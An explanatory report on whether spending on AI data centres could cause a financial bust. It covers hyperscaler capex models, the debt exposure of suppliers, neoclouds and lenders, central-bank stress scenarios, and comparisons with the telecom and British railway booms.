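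### Well insulated, or at risk of bankruptcy?

Wu thought big technology companies were "largely insulated" from an AI bust. Microsoft had left most of the building of AI models to OpenAI, Amazon would host anyone's models, and Meta gave its own away. Wu concluded that these companies expected to profit from the products around AI models rather than from the models themselves.

Wu compared the boom to a gold rush in which OpenAI and Anthropic dig for gold, Nvidia sells the shovels, and Meta makes jewellery, because better AI improves its advertising whoever develops it. If AI grew slowly, Amazon, Microsoft and Google might earn less from cloud computing than they wanted, but they would still have plenty of other customers. Wu thought the companies most at risk were the AI labs and the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

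Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, sounded much less confident in June 2026. They wrote that the four largest hyperscalers and Oracle "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately" with their spending. In their paper, they calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify that spending.

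In the model, companies add AI capital until another $100 of it earns only $40 a year, just enough to give investors $15 and replace the $25 that wears out. If AI suddenly becomes twice as productive, companies can profitably use twice as much capital. The model works backwards from what companies spend to the jump in productivity that would justify it.

The five companies spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they had $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter expected them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. In the simplest version of the model, the companies expand all at once in the first year and afterwards replace a quarter of the larger total each year. If *m* is the jump in productivity:

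*2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)*

This gives an *m* of about 2.7. The companies spend $155 billion on replacing old capital in the first year, about $1,050 billion on expansion, and about $1,250 billion on replacement over the next three years.

The calculation uses actual spending only up to 2025. The 2026 figure comes mostly from management forecasts and analysts' estimates, and no company had given formal guidance for 2027. The 2027 estimate may well be too low, because Wachter and Wachter put Alphabet's capex that year at $255 billion, and Alphabet has since said it expects to spend more than $300 billion.

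If AI productivity makes no further jumps after this one, the companies' AI capital must earn about $680 billion a year after 2030, up from $240 billion before the boom, according to a Wachter and Wachter presentation of the model. That $440 billion increase is demanding but not absurd. In July 2026, analysts expected the same five companies' operating cash flow, from all their businesses, to rise by about $340 billion in two years.

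For their spending to be sensible, managers would have to expect the 2.7-fold jump. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the model is not evidence that the managers are right. Managers may be too optimistic, as those at the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s were, or each may expect a market share so large that they cannot all win it. If so, the paper warns of falling share prices, missed interest payments and "perhaps bankruptcy". The presentation describes the alternative to a real boom as "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

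The paper therefore assumes bankruptcy rather than deriving it from its model. The model contains no debts or leases, and no profits from search or office software that could pay them. It can show that an investment was a mistake, but not that the company could not pay its debts.

Wu's argument also assumes that the companies can earn less from AI without getting into financial trouble, which was easier to believe when Alphabet and Amazon still had positive free cash flow. Since then, their commitments have grown far faster than their profits. Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI also seems to protect it less now that OpenAI has promised it $250 billion of business. Microsoft avoided much of the cost of developing models, but it is building data centres for a customer that may not be able to pay for them.

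Wu's view is still more convincing for the four largest hyperscalers. The company in the example gets half its planned AI revenue, cannot cancel its orders and can resell nothing, but its established profits are still enough to repay what it borrows. A real company would come much closer to failure if its established profits also fell sharply, or if it kept signing new commitments for several more years before the shortfall appeared. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also finds that the bubble-like risks are concentrated elsewhere, such as in highly valued AI labs and speculative data-centre projects.

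The warning applies much more to Oracle. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon's spending made sense if AI became 2.0 times as productive. The multiple was 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. More than half of Oracle's backlog in early 2026 may have come from OpenAI alone, and Oracle's own businesses do not bring in enough cash to pay for its construction.

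Cape Fear Advisors noted that Oracle's shares fell by 6% on 8 October, the day the Financial Times reported OpenAI's lower revenue figure. The two events may not be connected, but Oracle's investors have good reason to watch OpenAI's sales. The larger companies could get through a shortfall by cancelling orders where they can and building less, which would pass part of the loss to their suppliers and lenders.

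## Who else would lose if the hyperscalers cut back?

If demand falls short and a hyperscaler builds less, it keeps its own cash, but its suppliers lose income they were counting on. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. A 20% cut would save them about $146 billion a year, and the companies that sell them chips, buildings and equipment would lose the same amount in sales. Many of those suppliers also have debts, and they lack the profits from businesses such as search or office software that hyperscalers can use to repay theirs.

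### Chip makers, builders and power companies

If three quarters of a data centre's cost goes on equipment, a $146 billion cut would take about $110 billion from the makers of chips, servers and networking gear. Builders and other suppliers would lose the remaining $37 billion or so. The Bank of England pointed out in July 2026 that the whole AI supply chain depends on the investment decisions of the four largest hyperscalers and Oracle. A cut by these five companies could therefore lower the expected earnings of many suppliers at once.

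Chip sales can fall even while the use of AI is growing. If a cloud company with 100,000 servers expands by 50% one year and 20% the next, it buys 50,000 new servers in the first year but only 30,000 in the second, not counting replacements. Its supplier's sales to the company fall by 40% even though the company is still adding servers.

Some chip makers have also promised to support their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, could not sell. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up an SPV to borrow $35 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt, their maker, Broadcom, must cover the difference. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* points out that Broadcom's own sales would probably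 be falling too in those conditions, so the guarantee would be weakest when it was needed.

Broadcom's bonds have the highest spreads of the large chip makers because it has guaranteed so many customers' leases, according to 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026). A spread is the extra interest a bond pays above a safe benchmark, usually a government bond, so lenders seem to see these guarantees as a risk.

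Builders are exposed in much the same way as chip makers, since they need a new project whenever they finish one. They could also lose work to local bans on construction. After Democrats won the American midterm elections in November 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that such bans could affect about 45% of the country's planned data-centre capacity, according to 凤凰网.

Power companies depend more on the data centres already running, which will still need electricity if construction stops and whose contracts often require a minimum payment. Power companies are at risk when they build for future demand. If a power station lasts 30 years but has a 15-year contract with a data centre, its owner must find other customers for half its life. If the data centre never opens and the contract lets its developer withdraw, the owner needs other customers from the start.

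### Specialist cloud companies

CoreWeave and other neoclouds borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, in some cases to hyperscalers that have run short of capacity. A hyperscaler with empty data centres would have little reason to renew its rental contract. Until the contract expires, the neocloud's protection depends on the terms, and a ten-year contract is worth little to a lender if the customer can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

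Neoclouds need to keep borrowing to grow, and borrowing has become very expensive for them. In mid-October 2026 one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15%, compared with an average of 8.41% for companies with low credit ratings, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). By early December the yield was about 17.5%, according to 中财网. At that rate, a new $1 billion loan would cost $175 million a year in interest, about twice as much as at the October average for companies with low credit ratings.

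CoreWeave has said it will avoid expensive unsecured borrowing and use loans secured on its Nvidia chips. These loans are cheaper because the lender can take the chips if CoreWeave does not pay, but they leave less for its other lenders. If a neocloud failed owing $6 billion, all of it unsecured, and its chips sold for $4 billion, its lenders would get back 67 cents on the dollar. If half of the debt were secured on the chips, the secured lenders would get all $3 billion back and the others would get 33 cents on the dollar.

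*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) described CoreWeave as something of an early warning for other AI investments. The warning applies well to companies that depend on AI revenue alone, but poorly to Microsoft or Alphabet, which can borrow at a fraction of the cost.

### Economic growth

Growth depends on the change in spending, so the hyperscalers could slow the economy without cutting theirs. Chicago Booth puts the five companies' capex at about $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026. The increase equals 1.3% of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's. But many of the chips come from abroad, and imports do not count towards American output. If half of the extra spending went on imports, the rest would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth.

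If the companies spent the same amount again in 2027, their construction would add nothing to growth that year. If they cut spending by 20%, it would subtract about a quarter of a point. Growth could therefore be almost a full percentage point lower than the year before, and lower still once construction workers and suppliers began to spend less. Much of the remaining loss would fall on East Asia, which exports the chips.

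Some people would benefit from a cutback. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England thinks the AI boom may be pushing up interest rates around the world, because the hyperscalers are competing with other borrowers for money. If they borrowed less, governments, homebuyers and other companies might pay less interest. Construction workers and electrical equipment would also become available for other projects. But these benefits would probably come later than the losses from cancelled orders, especially if lenders had just lost money and become cautious.

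### Who lent the money?

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, has mapped the debt behind AI infrastructure in a working paper. His totals, published by the school, come to just over $1 trillion.

| Kind of debt | Amount ($bn) | Who has to keep paying |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | about 520 | The hyperscalers |
| Loans to data-centre projects | about 250 | The tenant, sometimes with a guarantor |
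| Securities backed by infrastructure and other assets | about 60 | Mostly tenants and other customers |
| Private credit | about 200 | Varies from loan to loan |
| Loans to specialist cloud companies, secured on chips and other assets | about 35 | The specialist company |

Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold most of the hyperscalers' bonds. Banks lend mainly to projects, and usually have the right to be repaid before other lenders. Insurers and pension funds also hold many of the safer asset-backed securities. Private-credit funds take more of the risk. Their money comes from pension plans, endowments and insurers, including some insurers owned by private equity firms.

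These figures show how much of each kind of debt exists, but not how much of it banks, insurers and pension funds each hold. The estimate for bonds is the most reliable, because companies sell most bonds publicly. The private-credit figure is Hepp's own estimate and could be very wrong. Hepp found guarantees and loans from suppliers too hard to measure. The table also excludes leases that have not begun, which the rating agency S&P put at about $675 billion and Morgan Stanley later at almost $1.1 trillion.

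AI's share of lending is growing quickly. According to the Bank of England, hyperscalers' debt made up only 3% of American investment-grade bonds at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of those sold in the first months of 2026. AI companies made up only 1% of one index of riskier bonds, but 41% of new sales in that market, excluding bonds that replaced older debt. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

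### Whose promise backs the debt?

About half of the debt in Hepp's map is a direct claim on a hyperscaler. A lender to a developer whose tenant is Microsoft is almost as well protected as a lender with a direct claim on Microsoft, as long as Microsoft cannot end its lease early.

The other half is harder to judge. A lender to a project with an AI lab as its tenant may hold a hyperscaler's guarantee, a chip maker's guarantee or only a claim on the equipment. A single deal can include several of these. In the Anthropic deal, the senior lenders have Broadcom's guarantee, while the junior lenders have a claim on chips whose second-hand value nobody yet knows.

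Hepp estimated that a severe fall in confidence would cause lenders to lose $60 billion to $140 billion. If the hyperscalers repaid all their own bonds, these losses would equal 11% to 26% of the remaining $545 billion of debt. Losses of that size would badly hurt a fund that specialised in AI lending. But the total is small for the financial system, and private-credit funds and their investors would take most of the first losses.

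These lenders may also have time to absorb the losses. A bank can fail within days if its depositors want their money back, but many AI lenders do not depend on short-term money. Hepp expects failed refinancings, delayed projects and gradual reductions in the value of loans. These may be less likely to cause a panic, but they would make it harder for regulators to see who was in trouble.

Some SPVs are using short bank loans to buy chips that they lease out for 15 to 19 years, according to 董 in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*. The SPVs must refinance those loans between 2028 and 2032. If the chips have lost value by then, new lenders might refuse, even if the tenant has never missed a payment. Some private-credit funds sold to the public have also had to limit withdrawals, the Bank of England noted in July.

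A pension fund can hold Alphabet's shares, a data-centre fund, a private-credit fund and an insurer's bonds, and list each under a different heading, even though all four may depend on demand for AI. Most such investors, though, have far more to lose from the shares than from the debt. If a fund has $30 billion in AI shares and $2 billion in AI debt, a 50% fall in the shares would cost it $15 billion, while losing a quarter of the debt would cost $500 million.

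### What falling share prices would do

The Bank of England calculated that AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of all the world's shares. Someone who buys a fund that follows the index, perhaps through a pension, therefore puts about half of the money into AI companies. If AI shares fell by 50% and everything else kept its value, the fund would lose about 25%.

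In Hepp's severe case, which Hepp intends as an illustration and not a forecast, AI shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, roughly a hundred times as much as lenders lose. Nobody has to default when a share price falls, but shareholders may spend less because they feel poorer. Suppose households own half of the shares, directly or through pensions, and spend three cents less a year for each dollar they lose. A fall of $12 trillion would then reduce their spending by $180 billion a year, more than the $146 billion that suppliers would lose from a 20% cut in capex.

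Investors who have borrowed to buy shares make the fall in share prices worse. A hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for large investors, might have $100 million of its own and borrow $200 million to buy $300 million of shares. If prices fall by 10%, it loses $30 million and has $70 million of its own left. To return to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $60 million of shares, which pushes prices down further. If prices fell by 40% before it could sell, its shares would be worth $180 million, too little to repay the $200 million loan.

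Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy, work in a similar way. A fund designed to deliver twice the daily return of an index holds $200 of exposure for every $100 of investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the fund has $190 of exposure and $90 of investors' money, so it must sell $10 of exposure that day to restore the two-to-one ratio.

Both kinds of borrowing were growing in 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told British MPs that this mattered for banks too, because the banking system ultimately provides the money (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Hedge funds also trade government bonds with borrowed money. If they lose heavily on AI shares, they may have to sell those bonds, even though governments did not cause the loss.

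### The Bank of England's scenario

In July 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario in which AI shares collapse because investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they hoped. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, spreads on corporate debt rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weaker for a long time. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points.

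Most of the loss of output comes from financial effects. Wider credit spreads account for 1.1 percentage points (about 50%), lower share prices for 0.8 (about 36%) and other effects for the remaining 0.3. Borrowing costs matter more than share prices because companies throughout the economy must pay them, including those that have never bought an AI chip. For a manufacturer replacing a £100 million loan, an increase of 350 basis points adds £3.5 million a year in interest.

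This scenario is very severe. AI companies make up half of the S&P 500, so their shares would have to fall by 90% to bring the index down by 45% on their own. If they fell by 60%, the rest of the market would have to fall by 30%. The Bank's scenario is therefore a general collapse that begins with AI.

It still judged that British banks could bear it. The damage to the economy was within the range of two earlier tests, in 2024 and 2025, which showed that the banks had enough capital to survive deep recessions and keep lending. Household and company debts in Britain were also low by past standards. A fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability.

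In the scenario, the markets for American and British government bonds keep working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be much worse if they did not. The result also applies to Britain, whose main share index contains few AI companies. Output could fall further in the United States, which has far more AI companies and data-centre construction to lose.

### A more worried tone

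The Bank of England was already concerned in July, but it thought that AI companies' modest debts had so far contained the risk. It also saw little evidence that their borrowing made it harder for others to borrow. By 26 November it was warning that AI finance was creating closer links across the global financial system, so stress in one part was increasingly likely to spread. It thought several weaknesses were now more likely to cause trouble at the same time, because governments' debts and interest rates were rising as well. It still thought British banks were resilient.

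In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed a fall in AI shares as one of three main risks to markets, along with cyberattacks and a rise in the interest that governments pay to borrow. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) examined 14 circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Trouble at one AI company could therefore reduce its suppliers' expected revenue, the value of their stakes in it and the safety of the debt. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reported that Jason Wu of the IMF called the effect of these deals a "triple whammy".

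According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF thought the three risks might not threaten financial stability by themselves, but could if weaknesses in the markets amplified them. It asked governments to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, partly because governments would have little room to support the economy after a crisis.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is also more worried about other investors than about banks. Its *Financial Stability Review* (ECB, 2026) concluded in November that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could lose money through their close links with funds and other non-bank investors. *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that European investors own many American technology shares and have also bought the bonds that AI companies now sell in euros.

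There is less evidence about the Federal Reserve. It has measured AI-related debt sales, but those figures don't show whether it thinks the borrowing is safe. Randall Kroszner, who served at the Fed with its present chair, Kevin Warsh, during the 2008 crisis, told the Treasury Committee in July that Warsh was very aware of the danger of financial crises. That is a former colleague's opinion and is weak evidence of what the Fed would do.

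If the Fed is still fighting inflation during an AI slump, it may be slower to cut interest rates and rescue investors than people would expect. Inflation was high in late 2026, and the ECB noted that the major central banks had been tightening policy. A slump would itself bring inflation down, though.

### The market falls of late 2026

AI shares and bonds fell from October 2026. On 5 November, after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100, an index with more technology companies, dropped 6.4%. 凤凰网 reported that shares lost more than $3 trillion in a day. Morningstar reported that companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in one week later that month, then recovered part of it.

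Lenders treated borrowers very differently. Reuters analysed 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033 and measured how far their spreads had risen in the three months to early December. The figures below are medians from The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), except the neocloud figure, which 中财网 reported from the same analysis.

| Borrower | Rise in spread (percentage points) |
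|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | 5.57 |

On a new loan of $1 billion, the increase in spreads would cost one of the four largest hyperscalers $1.5 million a year and a neocloud almost $56 million. This is good evidence that established profits reassure lenders, and also evidence that those profits do little to protect other companies from higher borrowing costs. Oracle's spread rose about twelve times as much as those of the four largest hyperscalers, because its debts are much larger relative to the cash it brings in.

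Insurance against default by Oracle and SpaceX has also become more expensive. 董 reported that in October the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 2.61% of the amount insured, which implied about a 20% chance of default over that period. The cost for SpaceX rose from about 1.1% in June to almost 2%. As with any default insurance, these prices probably overstate the risk of default.

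The wider bond market stayed fairly calm. Spreads on investment-grade bonds rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). At that rate, a 45% fall in shares would raise spreads by about half a percentage point, far less than the 3.5 points in the Bank of England's scenario. But that scenario covers corporate debt more generally. Spreads also tend to jump once lenders begin to fear defaults, so the effect of a 10% fall may be a poor guide to the effect of a 45% fall.

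Companies with the weakest ratings, known as CCC, did much worse. Their spread rose from nearly 10 percentage points in October to more than 12 in November. Most of these companies have nothing to do with building data centres. AI borrowing may have drawn money away from them, but higher interest rates and energy prices were hurting them too, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from AI.

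Hedge funds sold shares to reduce their borrowing, and the Bank of England found that this made the price falls larger. The selling had little effect on other markets, but the Bank warned that a larger fall could force the same investors to sell government bonds.

The largest hyperscalers could still raise enormous sums. In about a week before the election results, the four largest hyperscalers and Oracle sold $67 billion of bonds, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. Microsoft raised more than $25 billion of that in its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017. Goldman Sachs had not expected Microsoft to borrow that quarter. It thought some companies were raising money for 2027 early, in case investors later became less willing to lend.

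Investors were already demanding higher interest on AI companies' bonds. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported in September that investors were cautious about AI bonds but competed eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. In early November, according to 凤凰网, AI companies had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more than their existing bonds paid, compared with an average of 0.08 since the start of 2025. On $10 billion of bonds, the extra interest would be $18 million a year instead of $8 million, a very small amount for Alphabet or Microsoft.

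Weaker borrowers may have lost access altogether. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) reports that neoclouds shelved bond sales and banks demanded stricter terms even for projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee. The site uses AI to help write its articles and was relaying a Reuters report, so this is weaker evidence than the bond prices. If it is right, lenders valued a hyperscaler's guarantee somewhat less in November than in the summer.

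Goldman expects AI companies to borrow even more in 2027, including $440 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers and about $300 billion of debt for separate projects. The projects would have to sell most of their debt to the same investors who had just demanded spreads more than a percentage point higher. If those investors refused, the hyperscalers could put more of the buildings on their own balance sheets or build less.

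The hyperscalers had not chosen to build less when they last published their plans, in late October, and Amazon and Alphabet still expected to spend more in 2027. Share prices of chip makers and builders fell that autumn while their order books were still full. Those falls showed how investors react to the fear of a cutback, but suppliers and their lenders have not yet experienced one.

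## Is this safer than the telecom and railway booms?

American telecom suppliers and lenders went through a severe cutback between 2000 and 2002. New telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and most had no older business whose profits could repay the debt. The hyperscalers are much richer, but their spending is larger relative to the American economy, and they use far more outside money than they did in 2024.

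### The telecom bust

A 1996 law let new companies compete with America's established telephone companies, just as internet use was starting to grow quickly. Telecom companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to about $120 billion in 2000. In *Will data centers crash the economy?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) put the 2000 spending at about 1.2% of the country's output.

The new carriers earned little, so they sold shares and bonds. Some also borrowed from their equipment makers. Lucent, for example, lent money to Winstar, a high-speed internet provider, which went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent stopped lending. PBS's *Boom and Bust* described Winstar as one of hundreds of failures.

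Suppose a new carrier built a $1 billion network and borrowed $800 million of the cost at 11%, so it owed $88 million a year in interest. It expected annual revenue of $200 million and running costs of $80 million, which would have left $120 million, enough to pay the interest. If competition halved its prices, it would have only $20 million left and would need 68% more traffic to pay the interest.

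Bandwidth prices collapsed because several companies had laid cable along the same routes and new equipment let each strand of fibre carry more traffic. In 2002 only about 2.7% of the fibre was in use. That figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre, so companies had good reason to lay spare strands while the trench was open. But carriers had borrowed in expectation of traffic that did not arrive in time to cover their debts.

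InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the bust, put telecom companies' debt at $650 billion, or about 6% of annual US output. By the time of the article, the companies had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. WorldCom, the largest failure, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. Its bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares.

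Sales of unwanted networks raised even less. The OECD estimated that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, according to the Australian consultancy Caslon. That is about 13 cents on the dollar. Lenders would have recovered a larger share, because owners lose their money first. If debt had funded 60% of a network sold at this price, the lenders would have got back 22 cents on the dollar.

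Shareholders lost far more than lenders. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that shares in makers of communications equipment fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion. Among telephone companies, the "Baby Bells", the regional companies that inherited AT&T's local monopolies, suffered least. They still owned most of the country's local lines.

The Baby Bells are the closest parallel to the hyperscalers, and their experience supports the view that secure profits protect a company in a bust. Some of Europe's former monopolies did worse because they had borrowed heavily to buy mobile licences and other companies. BT had to raise £5.9 billion from its shareholders in 2001, and France Télécom needed help from the French state a year later. Both survived, but their steady income from telephone lines had not kept them out of financial trouble.

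American economic growth fell from about 4% in 2000 to 1% in 2001. The telecom bust was only one cause, along with the wider fall in technology shares and the attacks of September 2001. No large bank failed, and the recession was the mildest since the Second World War, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026).

The Federal Reserve also helped by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* warned in June 2026 that governments now have less room to respond because public debt and interest rates are high.

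### Railways bought in instalments

In the British railway boom of the 1840s, shareholders still owed much of the money for construction. Britain had about sixty railways before 1843, and within three years promoters had proposed at least 1,000 more lines. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, found that investors in the new companies paid an average deposit of less than 10% and promised to pay the rest when the company "called" for it during construction. At the peak, almost two hundred new railways had listed their shares, but the deposits would have paid for only about twenty of them.

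Partly paid shares magnified gains and losses. Suppose an investor paid £10 towards a £100 share. If the price of a fully paid share rose to £110, the partly paid one would be worth about £20, twice the deposit. If the price fell to £95, the partly paid share would be worth £5, and the investor would still owe the company £90.

Railway companies called on shareholders for capital in the years after the boom. Railway investment reached 5.7% of Britain's output in 1846 and 6.7% in 1847, and the demand for cash pushed share prices down. A parliamentary committee listed the scale of railway investment among the causes of the 1847 financial crisis. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls the boom an investment disaster that nevertheless gave the country a very useful national network.

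The hyperscalers' unstarted leases and chip orders are similar to these calls, because a company can commit to huge amounts of construction while paying little at first. But the railways depended on thousands of private investors to find the money, whereas Alphabet or Microsoft can pay much of it out of yearly cash flow.

America's railway boom ended in a banking panic. Jay Cooke & Company, a leading bank, failed in September 1873 because it could not sell enough bonds for a railway it was financing. Other banks then failed, and a long depression began. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes that boom as the last time private investment in a new kind of infrastructure reached 2% to 3% of output.

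### How large is the AI boom?

Aldasoro and colleagues made a more reassuring comparison in January 2026. They calculated that AI-related investment had risen by about 1% of American output, half the increase in technology investment in the 1990s and about the same as the increase in the shale oil boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large as the AI increase.

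They also found that growth in the year after six earlier booms was, on average, more than one percentage point lower than during the booms. The sharpest slowdown followed the American technology boom, although that boom was one of the smaller ones. Six cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and falling investment was not the only cause of the slowdowns. When America's oil boom ended in 1981, for example, the Federal Reserve was keeping interest rates very high to reduce inflation.

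The comparison's data ended in mid-2025. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put AI data centres and equipment in the United States at 0.8% of output in the first quarter of 2026. Slok instead counted all of the hyperscalers' capex, including spending abroad and on things other than AI. Van Nieuwerburgh projected in March that the build-out would average 2.8% of output from 2025 to 2032, and a later paper raised the projection to 3.63%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

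The table compares these figures with Campbell's for Britain, Van Nieuwerburgh's averages for earlier American booms and Slok's peaks. The 2026 figure assumes an American economy of $30 trillion.

| Investment | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 6.7% |
| American housing, 2005 peak | 6.6% |
| American railways, 1865–90 average | 2.4% |
| American telecoms, 2000 peak | 1.2% |
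| American telecoms, 1996–2003 average | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 | 0.8% |
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Four largest hyperscalers' planned capex, 2026 | about 2.4% |
| Hyperscalers' capex, forecast for 2027–29 | about 3% |
| AI infrastructure, projected 2025–32 average | 3.6% |

In early 2026, US spending on AI construction and equipment was still below the telecom peak, but the hyperscalers' total spending this year is about twice that peak. The US figure is a better guide to how much American growth depends on AI, and the hyperscalers' total is a better guide to how much money they must find.

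By June the BIS was more worried than its economists had been in January. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank's annual report compared AI with the canals of the 1830s, the British railways and the dot-com boom, each of which ended in a recession. As a share of output, even the highest projection for AI is only a little over half of the 1847 figure for Britain's railways. Semafor's claim in *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) that AI had "dwarfed" the railway and internet booms is therefore not true of Britain's railways by that measure.

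Warren and Gildea (2026) report in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that three quarters of about 200 booms in physical infrastructure ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices typically fell by 58% within three years of their peak. The true bust rate may be lower, because historians are more likely to remember a building boom that ended badly.

In earlier busts, companies had built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI revenue, by contrast, covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to 2.7 times its present level. AI is therefore in a better position than the telecom carriers were in 2000, but only if very fast growth continues.

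### Do crashes do more damage when debt pays for the boom?

In *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied recessions in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They looked for bubbles, defined as a large rise in share or house prices followed by a fall of at least 15%, and compared how output per person recovered. They left out the years from 2007 so that the global financial crisis would not dominate the results. The table gives their estimates.

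| Type of recession | Output per person after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | 1% lower | 7% higher |
| Share bubble | 2% lower | 4% higher |
| Housing bubble with fast credit growth | Lower than in a normal recession | Still below its starting level |

In a $30 trillion economy, the difference between 7% and 4% is $900 billion a year by the fifth year. After a housing bubble with fast credit growth, the difference would be more than $2.1 trillion. These are averages. The researchers do not claim the bubbles caused the losses, since share prices may fall because investors expect a recession.

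In the 2016 estimates, credit growth made a clear difference to the recovery only after housing bubbles. After a share bubble, the recovery was about the same whether credit had grown quickly or slowly. People often summarise this research more broadly, as showing that crashes do more damage when debt has paid for the boom. The three economists' 2015 paper supports that summary, because it concluded that bubbles combined with credit growth were the greatest risk to financial stability.

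Jordà and colleagues attribute the difference to who borrows. Most people need a mortgage to buy a house, but few borrow to buy shares. When house prices fall, many households cut their spending to pay down debt, which reduces output and pushes house prices down further. The telecom bust fits this explanation. Telecom companies had large debts, but American household debt had not risen much relative to income during the 1990s.

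In 2024 the AI boom was close to the mildest case in this research. The largest hyperscalers were paying for construction out of operating cash flow, so a crash would have hurt mainly their shareholders, though the losses could still have been enormous. The fall in technology shares between 2000 and 2002 cut the Nasdaq's value by about $5 trillion, or about half of America's yearly output at the time. The $10 trillion to $14 trillion loss in Hepp's severe case for AI would be a third to almost half of yearly output.

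By late 2026 the AI boom had come to look more like the telecom boom. AI infrastructure debt of just over $1 trillion equals about 3.5% of American output, a little over half the level that telecom companies' debt reached in the bust. If AI companies borrow the further $740 billion that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027 and repay nothing, their debt will reach about 6% of output, the same as telecom's. Leases that have not begun would add to this. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argued in November that the longer the investment and "financial engineering" continue, the worse the end is likely to be.

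AI debt as large as the telecom debt could still cause smaller losses, because the hyperscalers themselves owe about half of it and are much better able to repay than the new telecom carriers were. The AI boom is also very different from a housing bubble, because few households have borrowed to pay for data centres.

### Could data-centre loans cause a banking crisis?

In August 2025 Smith used the 2015 paper by Jordà and colleagues to argue that the danger depends on who lends the money. Smith noted that the paper's measure of credit covers bank loans but not bonds. Telecom companies borrowed mainly through bonds, so bondholders lost money but banks could keep lending. In 2008 banks held much of the bad debt.

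Smith was therefore not very worried about data centres that companies paid for with cash, shares or bonds. The greater danger was private credit, because the funds that make these loans also borrow from banks. Private equity and private credit firms received 1% of American banks' loans to other financial companies in 2013, but 14% by 2025. Life insurers were also lending to private-credit funds and investing in them.

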